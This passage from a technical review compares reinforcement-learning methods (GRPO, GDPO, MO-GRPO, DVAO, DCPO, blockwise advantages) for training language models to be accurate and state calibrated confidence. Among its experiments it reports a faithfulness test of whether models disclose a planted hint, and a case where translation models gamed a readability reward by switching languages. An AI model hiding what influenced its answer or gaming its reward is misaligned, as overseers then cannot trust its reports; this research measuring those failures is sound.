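Sun and colleagues also removed individual rewards from the smallest model's training. In their figures, calibration was better without the confidence reward on three of four datasets, although they describe it as worse. Without that reward, ECE fell from 0.305 to 0.116 on AIME 2024, from 0.279 to 0.140 on GPQA-Diamond and from 0.118 to 0.070 on GSM8K, but rose from 0.080 to 0.136 on MATH-500.

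Variation between training runs is an unlikely explanation. Sun and colleagues trained the full version three more times, and every run had a higher ECE on those three datasets than the version without the confidence reward. They trained that version only once, so the result isn't conclusive, but there is no clear evidence that the confidence reward improved calibration. The model may have learned most of its confidence behaviour from the solutions it imitated.

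The evidence on rationales is more encouraging, although it depends on the measure. QwQ-32B, a judge from the same family as the trained models, strongly preferred ReFIne's reasoning for readability. Claude Opus rated about half of the pairs from the largest models as equal and slightly preferred ReFIne in the rest. Human raters preferred ReFIne in 52.4% of 240 comparisons and Plain in 46.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

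To test whether the early sections (interpretation, facts and plan) affect the answer, Sun and colleagues took responses with correct answers, multiplied the numbers in those sections by random factors, and let the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy fell by 27 to 50 points for the smallest model and 4 to 19 points for the largest, which often detected the mismatch when it reread the question. The drops in accuracy show that the sections influence the answer, which a judge's score for the text alone cannot establish.

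In a second test, similar to the earlier example of the user's guess about Jupiter, Sun and colleagues added a remark that a professor had indicated the correct answer. They then looked at cases where the model's answer changed from wrong to right. On AIME 2024, the largest ReFIne model mentioned the remark in 96% of these cases, compared with 66% for Plain. On GPQA-Diamond, the figures were 86% and 82%. The facts section probably helps, because the model is supposed to list everything it was given there, including the remark. Training the smallest model without the reference reward lowered the rate by 1 to 7 percentage points on three of four datasets and raised it by 4 points on GSM8K. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the format the model learned by imitation.

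## What group-relative normalisation does to a combined reward

CoRA and ReFIne each use a formula to set how much a correct answer, well-judged confidence and a good rationale count towards the reward. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves the gaps between responses unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales them by a different factor for each question. A very small gap on one question can therefore change the model as much as a large one on another.

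### How a small gap becomes a large update

RLCR's reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Suppose four responses to a question are all correct, with confidences of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. Their rewards are 0.9900, 0.9936, 0.9964 and 0.9984. The standard deviation is only 0.0032, so subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages between −1.46 and 1.20.

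On a second question, two responses are right and two are wrong, all with a confidence of 0.9. The right ones get a reward of 0.99 and the wrong ones −0.81. The standard deviation is 0.9, so the advantages are 1 and −1.

| Group of four | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| All right, confidences 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | −1.46, −0.32, 0.57, 1.20 | −0.0046, −0.0010, 0.0018, 0.0038 |
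| Two right, two wrong, all 0.90 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.9, 0.9, −0.9, −0.9 |
| All wrong, confidences 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 | 1.33, 0.46, −0.44, −1.35 | 0.055, 0.019, −0.018, −0.056 |

Under the formula, a right answer scores 1.8 points more than a wrong one at this confidence, while raising the confidence of a right answer from 0.90 to 0.96 adds less than 0.01. The division gives both differences about the same effect on training, whereas without it the difference between right and wrong has roughly 200 times more effect.

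In the table's third group, where every answer is wrong, the rewards are about 13 times as spread out as in the all-right group, because the squared error is much steeper for wrong answers at high confidence. Calibration under a proper score depends on this imbalance. For a model that states about 0.93, one downward push on confidence from a wrong group balances about 13 upward pushes from right groups, so the pushes cancel when the model is right 13 times in 14, or 93% of the time. Dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the pushes equal in size, so they cancel when the model is right only half the time. A model that states 0.93 and is right 60% of the time would then learn to state an even higher confidence.

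### GRPO on outcomes that are partly random

This drift towards extreme confidence appears in experiments. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome that is partly random. The reward was a proper score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO and leave-one-out training.

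The first task was a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own chance of a "yes", drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model, a minimal stand-in for a language model, produced a single token, which was one of 99 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99.

The second task used real experiments in which biologists used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to reduce the activity of one gene at a time in human cells. Qwen3-4B had to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity, which the prompt described by 15 marker genes. The training data contained equal numbers of strong and weak effects, and the test used genes held out of training.

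| Training method | ECE, simulation | AUROC, simulation | ECE, gene task | AUROC, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The problem did not show up in accuracy. If a prediction above 0.5 counts as a "yes", all four methods were right 75% of the time in the simulation and 67–68% of the time on the gene task.

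In the simulation, the model trained with GRPO learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true chance above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. If true chances are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, they average 0.75, so a prediction of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average. AUROC also fell, because a model that predicts only two values cannot rank a category with a true chance of 0.95 above one with a true chance of 0.55.

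Bereket and Leskovec varied the number of updates per batch and the clipping threshold in the simulation. GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239 in every setting, so clipping did not cause the calibration error.

The gene task may overstate how badly GRPO performs in practice. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same training step, although its validation reward had begun to fall early, because they wanted to see the result of continued training. An earlier GRPO checkpoint would probably have been less overconfident.

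### Why the division favours extreme probabilities

All responses in a group predict the same event, so they all face the same outcome. Let $p$ be the true chance of a "yes" and $c$ the probability a response states. The reward is $r_1(c)$ if the outcome is "yes" and $r_0(c)$ if it is "no". For each outcome, the group's rewards have a mean ($\mu_1$ or $\mu_0$) and a standard deviation ($\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_0$). In a large group, the expected advantage is approximately

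$$p\,\frac{r_1(c)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}+(1-p)\,\frac{r_0(c)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Without the two standard deviations, this is the true expected benefit of stating $c$. Subtracting the group mean only multiplies that benefit by a constant, $(G-1)/G$, so it is still greatest when $c$ is the true probability.

The two standard deviations are about equal while the model's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there is little bias at first. As the predictions gather above one half, $\sigma_0$ grows larger than $\sigma_1$. Dividing by the standard deviations then weakens the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for being right. The model becomes more confident, which widens the gap between the standard deviations and strengthens the bias.

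For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group of four responses, scored with the Brier score, state probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Stated probability | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Expected, with the division | Expected, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.50 | 1.28 | −0.66 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | −0.26 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
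| 0.9 | 1.14 | −1.40 | 0.38 | −0.025 |

Without the division, the true probability of 0.7 has the highest expected advantage and 0.9 has the lowest. With the division, 0.9 has the highest expected advantage, and the update slightly discourages 0.7.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated advantages for the Brier score and found the same pattern, but they trained models only on the logarithmic reward. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on each reward. The model searched news articles and forecast real events with two or more possible outcomes. For each reward, they compared GRPO with and without the division. The division made both scores progressively worse during training, including the one not used for training, but did not significantly change accuracy. Most of the damage was to calibration, with little to the model's ability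 to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Ye and colleagues also derive the target that the division puts in place of the true probabilities. If outcome $k$ has a true chance $q_k$ and the rewards under that outcome have a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, a large group pushes the model towards

$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

This leaves out the small constant that implementations add to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. For a yes/no event and predictions close to $c$, the Brier score's spread is roughly proportional to $1-c$ if the event happens and to $c$ if it does not. If the true probability is 0.70 and the model states 0.70, normalisation therefore moves its target to 0.84. Once the model states 0.84, the target becomes 0.92, and so on towards 1. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes,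 although in these experiments it made them too extreme.

In ordinary question answering, by contrast, a group can contain both right and wrong responses. The gap in correctness keeps the standard deviation large, so small differences in confidence stay small after normalisation. The bias should be strongest on questions where the responses are all right or all wrong. Training makes such groups more common because it concentrates probability on one answer. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since neither set of experiments combined a probability score with a reward for correct answers.

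### What summing the rewards first leaves out

The division also affects rewards that have nothing to do with confidence. Suppose a response can earn 1 point for a right answer and 1 for the right format, and the group has two responses. In one case, the first response earns nothing and the second earns one of the points, for totals of 0 and 1. In another, the second response earns both, for totals of 0 and 2. As Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO*, GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases, −0.71 and 0.71. (Dividing by $G$ instead of $G-1$ in the standard deviation gives −1 and 1.)

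In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always removes the size of the difference between the rewards and keeps only its sign, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Larger groups keep some information about size, because the advantages still reflect the relative spacing of the rewards.

Subtracting the mean without dividing restores the difference between the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. However, a right answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both have a total of 1, and no later step can separate them because the sum has discarded the difference. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa* that for continuous rewards, such as confidence scores, a response's advantage also depends only on its total once the other responses are fixed.

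GRPO gives the same advantage to responses in a group that have the same total reward. This is a defect only if the total doesn't match the designer's priorities. Giving correctness and format one point each makes them equally valuable, and GRPO's advantages reflect that weighting. If a correct answer should count for more, the simplest fix is to increase the weight of correctness in the reward formula.

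### GDPO

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, normalises each reward before adding them. For response $j$ and reward $k$, with a chosen weight $w_k$, it computes

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover one reward within one group. It then subtracts the mean of all $A_j$ in the training batch and divides by their standard deviation. This last step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds more rewards. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

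In the example with two responses, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, because the reward that neither response earned contributes 0. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41, because each of the two rewards contributes −0.71 to the first response and 0.71 to the second. If both cases are in the same batch, the batch step rescales them by the same factor, so the advantages in the second case remain twice as large.

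GDPO can also give different advantages to responses with equal total rewards. Suppose that, in a group of four, only the first response has the correct answer and only the second and third have the correct format. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. Before normalising across the batch, GDPO gives the first 0.73 and the second and third 0.42 each. The correct answer counts for more because it is rarer in this group. If two responses had the correct answer and only one had the correct format, format would count for more.

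Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO gives an update in a case where, with equal weights, it gives none. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All totals are 1, so GRPO gives no update. Under GDPO, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

### Results with GDPO

The first experiments trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and used the right format in 80.7% of responses with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and format by 0.6 points over GRPO.

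Removing the division from GRPO fixed calibration for Bereket and Leskovec, but it failed here. Accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the responses had the right format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The size of the rewards may also have contributed. When all responses in a group have the same correctness score, the division scales up any difference in format to have a full-sized effect. Without the division, that difference is at most 1 point, while differences in correctness can reach 6. The scaling that makes confidence too extreme can therefore help a model learn a simple format.

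The maths experiments used two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME.

| Model | Accuracy before / GRPO / GDPO, % | Over the limit before / GRPO / GDPO, % |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1 |

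GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more responses within the limit, but both methods ended below the original accuracy on this test. On easier maths sets, the two methods often scored within a point of each other for the larger models. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for programs that run without errors, GDPO passed about as many coding tests as GRPO but produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

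Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly. Lowering the weight to 0.25 made a clear difference.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers, a gate similar to the one in ReCode, raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. This was above the original model's accuracy, although 12.3% of responses now exceeded the length limit. With the same gate, GRPO reached 53.3%, and 29.2% of its responses exceeded the limit.

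### What separate normalisation costs

GDPO still magnifies small differences in confidence. In the all-right group from the start of this section, correctness contributes nothing because every response is right, but the confidence scores still become −1.46, −0.32, 0.57 and 1.20. In the mixed group, correctness and confidence each contribute 1 or −1, for totals of 2 and −2. If these two groups made up a whole batch, the final step would divide these totals by 1.58. Advantages would then range from −0.92 to 0.76 in the all-right group and be ±1.26 in the mixed group, so a tiny difference in confidence would still have more than half the effect of the difference between right and wrong.

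Separate normalisation can even make the problem worse. Suppose three of four responses are right, with confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, and the fourth is wrong, with a confidence of 0.10. RLCR's formula gives each right response a reward of about 0.99 and the wrong one −0.01.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
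| Right, 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Right, 0.89 | 0.988 | 0.57 | −1.15 |
| Wrong, 0.10 | −0.010 | −1.73 | −1.15 |

Three of the four squared errors are 0.0100 and the other is 0.0121. Because nothing else varies in that reward, normalisation turns this difference of 0.0021 into a penalty as large as the one for the only wrong answer. GDPO therefore discourages a right answer with 0.89 confidence exactly as strongly as the wrong answer. This could not happen under the original formula, which always gives a right answer a higher reward than a wrong one.

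Normalising each reward separately also changes what the weights mean. In a sum of raw rewards, a weight sets how much a point of one reward counts relative to a point of another. After separate normalisation, the weight applies per standard deviation, and the standard deviation differs from group to group. Multiplying a reward by 0.2 before normalising it has no effect, because its standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. If a developer normalised CoRA's terms separately, the coefficients of 0.2 and 0.1 on its confidence penalties would have no effect unless the developer reapplied them after normalisation.

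### MO-GRPO and DVAO

MO-GRPO (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) predates GDPO and normalises each reward separately in the same way, with equal weights and no batch step. It is designed to keep a reward that varies a lot from dominating one that varies little. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. With MO-GRPO, both are 0.71. Rescaling a raw reward has no effect in MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues present as a benefit. This is useful when the scales are arbitrary, as with two unrelated scoring models, but harmful when the designer chose them deliberately, as in a correctness-plus-Brier reward.

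MO-GRPO was tested on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Before training, 14.7% of Llama 3.2 3B's translations into Chinese were not in Chinese. Training with GRPO raised this to 68.7%, because outputs in other languages could score higher on readability. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 70.7%, since removing the division leaves the balance between rewards within a group unchanged. MO-GRPO lowered the rate to 5.6%. When a large penalty for text in the wrong language was added to the reward, the rate was 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, so correcting the reward removed nearly all of the difference between the two methods.

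DVAO (Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization), by Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiplies each normalised reward by a weight that grows with its standard deviation. With $\sigma_k$ for the standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group and $A_{k,j}$ for its normalised value for response $j$, the advantage is

$$A_j=\frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_{k,j}}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}=\frac{R_j-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k},\qquad R_j=\sum_k w_k r_{k,j}$$

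The second form follows because multiplying a normalised reward by its standard deviation undoes the normalisation. DVAO is therefore GRPO with a different denominator. It ranks the responses in a group as GRPO does and keeps the meaning of the chosen weights. Only the size of a group's update changes, and it shrinks when the rewards conflict. For example, one response might earn 1 and 0 on two equally weighted rewards while the other earns 0 and 0.5. GRPO's advantages are then 1 and −1, while DVAO's are 0.33 and −0.33.

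DVAO does not solve the confidence problem. When only confidence varies, DVAO's denominator is the same as GRPO's. The all-correct group at the start of this section has the same advantages under both methods, and so does the mixed group.

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on maths with a length limit and on tool calling with a required format. "Separate" in the table means separate normalisation without a batch step, as in MO-GRPO. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of responses that met the length or format requirement, both in percent.

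| Task and model | Sum first (GRPO) | Separate | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 39.0 / 96.4 | 38.8 / 96.2 | 13.4 / 97.8 | 42.2 / 99.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 46.3 / 98.7 | 45.4 / 98.8 | 14.7 / 100.0 | 47.5 / 99.9 |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 / 60.5 | 53.5 / 64.7 | 52.7 / 65.9 | 56.7 / 76.7 |
| Tools, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 / 76.4 | 44.3 / 68.0 | 60.1 / 68.1 | 63.0 / 79.2 |

DVAO had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons. Within a question, it differs from GRPO only by a constant factor, so its gains over GRPO must come from how much weight it gives each question.

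GDPO's maths results here are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues. Models trained with it ended far below even the untrained models, which scored 25.8% and 33.3%. Each group's advantages already average zero, so GDPO's batch step only divides the whole batch by one number. This changes the size of the updates but not their balance, so a score at least 25 points below that of separate normalisation suggests unstable training or a difference in implementation. The conflict is a reason to treat both sets of results with caution.

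### The missing test on confidence rewards

None of the experiments with GDPO, MO-GRPO or DVAO described here included a reward for calibrated confidence. Their second rewards were for format, length, readability or working code.

The closest case is *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026), which applies GDPO's separate normalisation to training without known answers. The method rewards a response for the share of sampled responses that agree with its answer and for self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. When Joarder and colleagues added the two rewards before normalising, self-certainty dominated the update by about a factor of ten and accuracy suffered. Separate normalisation reduced this imbalance, but training still broke down around step 240 unless they also penalised the tokens most responsible for the loss of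 variety.

That experiment shows that a confidence signal can overwhelm another reward, but it provides little evidence about calibration, because self-certainty rewards the model for being certain whether or not it is right. A direct test would train the same model on the correctness-plus-Brier reward once with each of these advantage formulas and compare accuracy and ECE.

Until such a test exists, the evidence favours leaving out the division by each group's standard deviation when a reward contains a proper score. If the updates need rescaling, dividing the mean-subtracted totals by a single number for the whole batch would preserve the balance between right and wrong outcomes. A developer who also needs a strict format could give the format reward a larger weight, so that it still has an effect without the per-group division.

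## Sending separate rewards to separate parts of the response

GDPO normalises the correctness and confidence rewards separately, but then adds them into one advantage for every token of the response. RLCR, CoRA and ReFIne also use a single advantage. Each reward therefore affects the training of both the solution and the confidence statement.

Suppose a model generates a group of four responses to a problem, and all four are correct. One states a confidence of 0.3, so RLCR's formula gives it a reward of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. The other three state 0.9 and receive 0.99 each. GRPO then gives the first response an advantage of −1.73, which makes all of its tokens less likely, including those in the correct solution.

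A lucky guess has the opposite effect. Suppose one response guesses the right answer and states a confidence of 0.9, while three wrong responses state 0.2. The guess has an advantage of 1.73, so training makes a stated confidence of 0.9 more likely on this question, even though the model answered it correctly in only one of four attempts.

### DCPO

DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) gives the solution and the confidence separate advantages. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, have the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens get an advantage based on a second reward:

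$$r_i=-|c_i-t_i|,\qquad t_i=\lambda\,\bar a+(1-\lambda)\,a_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated confidence of response $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if wrong, and $\bar a$ is the share of right answers in the group. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.5. GRPO's usual normalisation applies to each reward separately.

In the lucky-guess example, $\bar a$ is 0.25, so the target is 0.625 for the guess and 0.125 for the wrong answers. The guess's confidence differs from its target by 0.275, and the confidence of each wrong answer differs from its target by 0.075.

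| Response | One advantage for all tokens (RLCR) | DCPO, reasoning and answer | DCPO, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution stating 0.3 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Lucky guess stating 0.9 | 1.73 | 1.73 | −1.73 |

DCPO discourages both confidence statements without discouraging the sound solution. It still reinforces the reasoning behind the lucky guess, because it rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness.

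### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proof that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. For one question, let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the response's confidence. Training can lower average confidence by making confident responses less likely. If those responses are right more often than the others, accuracy falls too. The inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, is

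$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average confidence and $\ell$ is the calibration error. Both factors after the minus sign are positive under the proof's assumptions.

However, the proof treats the model's accuracy $a$ as a fixed target, although training changes it. If the error is the squared gap $(\bar c-a)^2$ and the target moves with the model, the inner product becomes

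$$2(\bar c-a)\big(\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big)$$

With a moving target, the inner product is never negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance of a 0/1 outcome with a number between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the outcome's variance. For a model that is right 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, the inner product is −0.015 with a fixed target and +0.13 with a moving one. The sign changes because higher accuracy also narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence when the target moves.

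The goals of accuracy and calibrated confidence also do not conflict at the optimum. Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR's reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that it is correct. Tan and colleagues extend this result to other rewards. But the result does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum without losing accuracy on the way.

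RLCR changes the course of training by rewarding gains in accuracy less on hard questions and more on easy ones than correctness-only training does. If confidence is calibrated, an answer with chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.10 to 0.11 then adds 0.0021 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.0181. Under correctness-only training, either increase adds 0.01. Dividing by each group's standard deviation can offset some of this difference.

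A shared advantage also makes individual confidence updates noisier. The answer is already fixed when the model writes its confidence, so without the division, the correctness reward does not change the average direction of these updates. Separate advantages can therefore help even if the two goals do not fundamentally conflict.

### Group accuracy as a target

Group accuracy is a less noisy target than a single outcome because it averages several attempts. But it is the same for every response to a question, so it can teach the model how hard the question is without teaching it which of its answers are right. DCPO mixes the two targets as a compromise.

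Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, so the model may have no incentive to be calibrated. Expected squared error is lowest when the confidence equals the mean of the target, while expected absolute error is lowest when it equals the median. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a question and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Expected squared error is then lowest at a confidence of 0.70, which matches the model's true accuracy, but expected absolute error is lowest at 0.85. If the model is right 30% of the time, expected absolute error is lowest at 0.15. In both cases, the confidence that minimizes absolute error is halfway between the true accuracy and whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer.

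A target that depends on the group can also cause a problem, which *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* analyses for rewards such as diversity bonuses. If a response raises the rewards of the others in its group, it also raises the group mean, and subtracting that mean lowers the response's own advantage. DCPO avoids this because confidence tokens cannot change whether the other answers are right.

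If all tokens shared one advantage, the confidence reward would again work against accuracy. In a group of eight, one more right answer raises every other response's target by 0.0625. If those responses are overconfident, their rewards rise by up to the same amount, and GRPO would subtract up to 0.0625 from the right answer's expected advantage. This reduction is small compared with the full point for correctness.

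### Results with DCPO

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and code, with eight responses per question, and repeated the maths experiment on two other models. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for maths and three for code.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO / RLCR / DCPO, % | ECE, GRPO / RLCR / DCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 57.4 / 56.5 / 60.8 | 0.372 / 0.139 / 0.128 |
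| Maths, Qwen3-14B | 64.3 / 59.8 / 64.5 | 0.217 / 0.140 / 0.135 |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 / 10.6 / 14.1 | 0.550 / 0.334 / 0.315 |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 51.4 / 48.2 / 51.5 | 0.287 / 0.186 / 0.175 |

The first GRPO result comes from a prompt that asks the model for its confidence. Without that request, GRPO's accuracy was 60.4%, so DCPO roughly matches GRPO on accuracy in every row. The main benefit of separating the rewards here is accuracy, since DCPO is 3 to 5 points more accurate than RLCR but its ECE is at most 0.02 lower.

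DCPO's confidence scores also separated correct from incorrect answers better than RLCR's did. DCPO's AUROC was 0.91 to RLCR's 0.82 on AIME 2024, and 0.95 to 0.62 on AIME 2025. Each test has only 30 problems, and Ma and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs.

Removing the separation from DCPO lowered maths accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. This is more direct evidence that separation helps than the comparison with RLCR. But the unseparated version had almost twice the ECE of RLCR, which also uses a single advantage, so some of its poor calibration probably comes from the confidence reward itself.

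Changing the target affected accuracy as well as calibration:

| Weight on group accuracy, $\lambda$ | Accuracy, % | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7 | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5 | 0.209 |

The confidence reward is not applied directly to the solution tokens, so if the separation were complete, accuracy would not change. Some of the variation in accuracy may be noise between runs. The rest would have to come from the weights that the solution and the confidence share.

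Another way to separate the goals is to train for them in sequence. ReDoubt, a method from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), first trains a model for correctness and then optimises its confidence with a clipped logarithmic score.

### Blockwise Advantage Estimation

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea to any response made of distinct blocks of text, giving each block its own reward and advantage. In the main experiments, the first block contains the reasoning and answer and is rewarded for correctness. The second contains an analysis of the model's uncertainty and a confidence number, and its reward is the negative squared error of that number.

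The method averages the loss within each block and then adds the averages, so a short confidence report counts as much as a long solution. DCPO instead averages the loss over all the tokens in the response. Responses in its maths runs average about 1,300 tokens, and a ten-token confidence statement would make up less than 1% of a response that long.

The second block also needs a different baseline (the value that training subtracts from a reward to get the advantage). The group mean is a fair baseline for solutions, because all solutions to a question start from the same prompt, but confidence reports follow different solutions, some right and some wrong. Suppose two responses are right, two are wrong, and all four state a confidence of 0.7. The confidence reward is −0.09 for each right response and −0.49 for each wrong one, so the mean is −0.29. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives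 the same stated confidence an advantage of 0.20 after a right answer and −0.20 after a wrong one.

An ideal baseline would be the average reward over many confidence reports written after the same solution, but sampling these for every solution is expensive. The outcome-conditioned baseline instead uses the average reward of responses in the group with the same outcome:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j:\,a_j=a_i} r_j$$

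where $n_i$ is the number of such responses, including response $i$. In the example, all four advantages become zero. To test this approximation, Pavlenko and colleagues took solutions to 100 maths problems and sampled 32 confidence reports after each solution. The outcome-conditioned baseline came closer to the resulting advantages than the group mean or the batch mean did.

Using a separate baseline for each outcome works less well when one outcome is rare. If only one of 32 responses is right, its baseline equals its own reward, so its confidence gets no update. If two of the 32 are right and the model can't tell which, the updates balance at a confidence of 1/30, or about 0.03, although accuracy is 0.06. Calculating each response's baseline from only the other responses with the same outcome would remove this bias when each outcome has at least two responses. Pavlenko and colleagues acknowledge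 that small subgroups make the baseline noisy. Doubling the group size to 64 slightly lowered ECE but also lowered accuracy on two of three tests, which they attribute to training on half as many different questions.

The table compares RLCR with separate blocks under each baseline. "AIME" combines the 2023 to 2025 competitions.

| Model and test | Accuracy, RLCR / group mean / outcome-conditioned, % | ECE, same order |
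|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 68.7 / 66.4 / 67.9 | 0.059 / 0.069 / 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH-500 | 75.0 / 72.7 / 75.1 | 0.043 / 0.020 / 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSM8K | 88.9 / 87.8 / 89.7 | 0.037 / 0.030 / 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, AIME | 9.4 / 8.2 / 9.5 | 0.092 / 0.094 / 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 78.6 / 76.6 / 77.3 | 0.031 / 0.032 / 0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 89.8 / 82.4 / 89.1 | 0.032 / 0.125 / 0.032 |
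| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME | 11.9 / 12.1 / 12.9 | 0.132 / 0.094 / 0.096 |

With the outcome-conditioned baseline, separate blocks perform about as well as RLCR. The clearest gain is in ECE on the 3-billion-parameter model, while accuracy differs by about one point or less in either direction. The group-mean baseline did much worse on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, reaching 82.4% accuracy. The two baselines differ only in how they train the confidence block, so the lower accuracy is further evidence that confidence training can affect solutions through the shared weights.

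These results make DCPO's advantage over RLCR look less general. The results may differ because Ma and colleagues define GRPO with division by the group's standard deviation, which can distort a Brier reward. Pavlenko and colleagues omit that division in all their methods, including RLCR. The models, training data and group sizes also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

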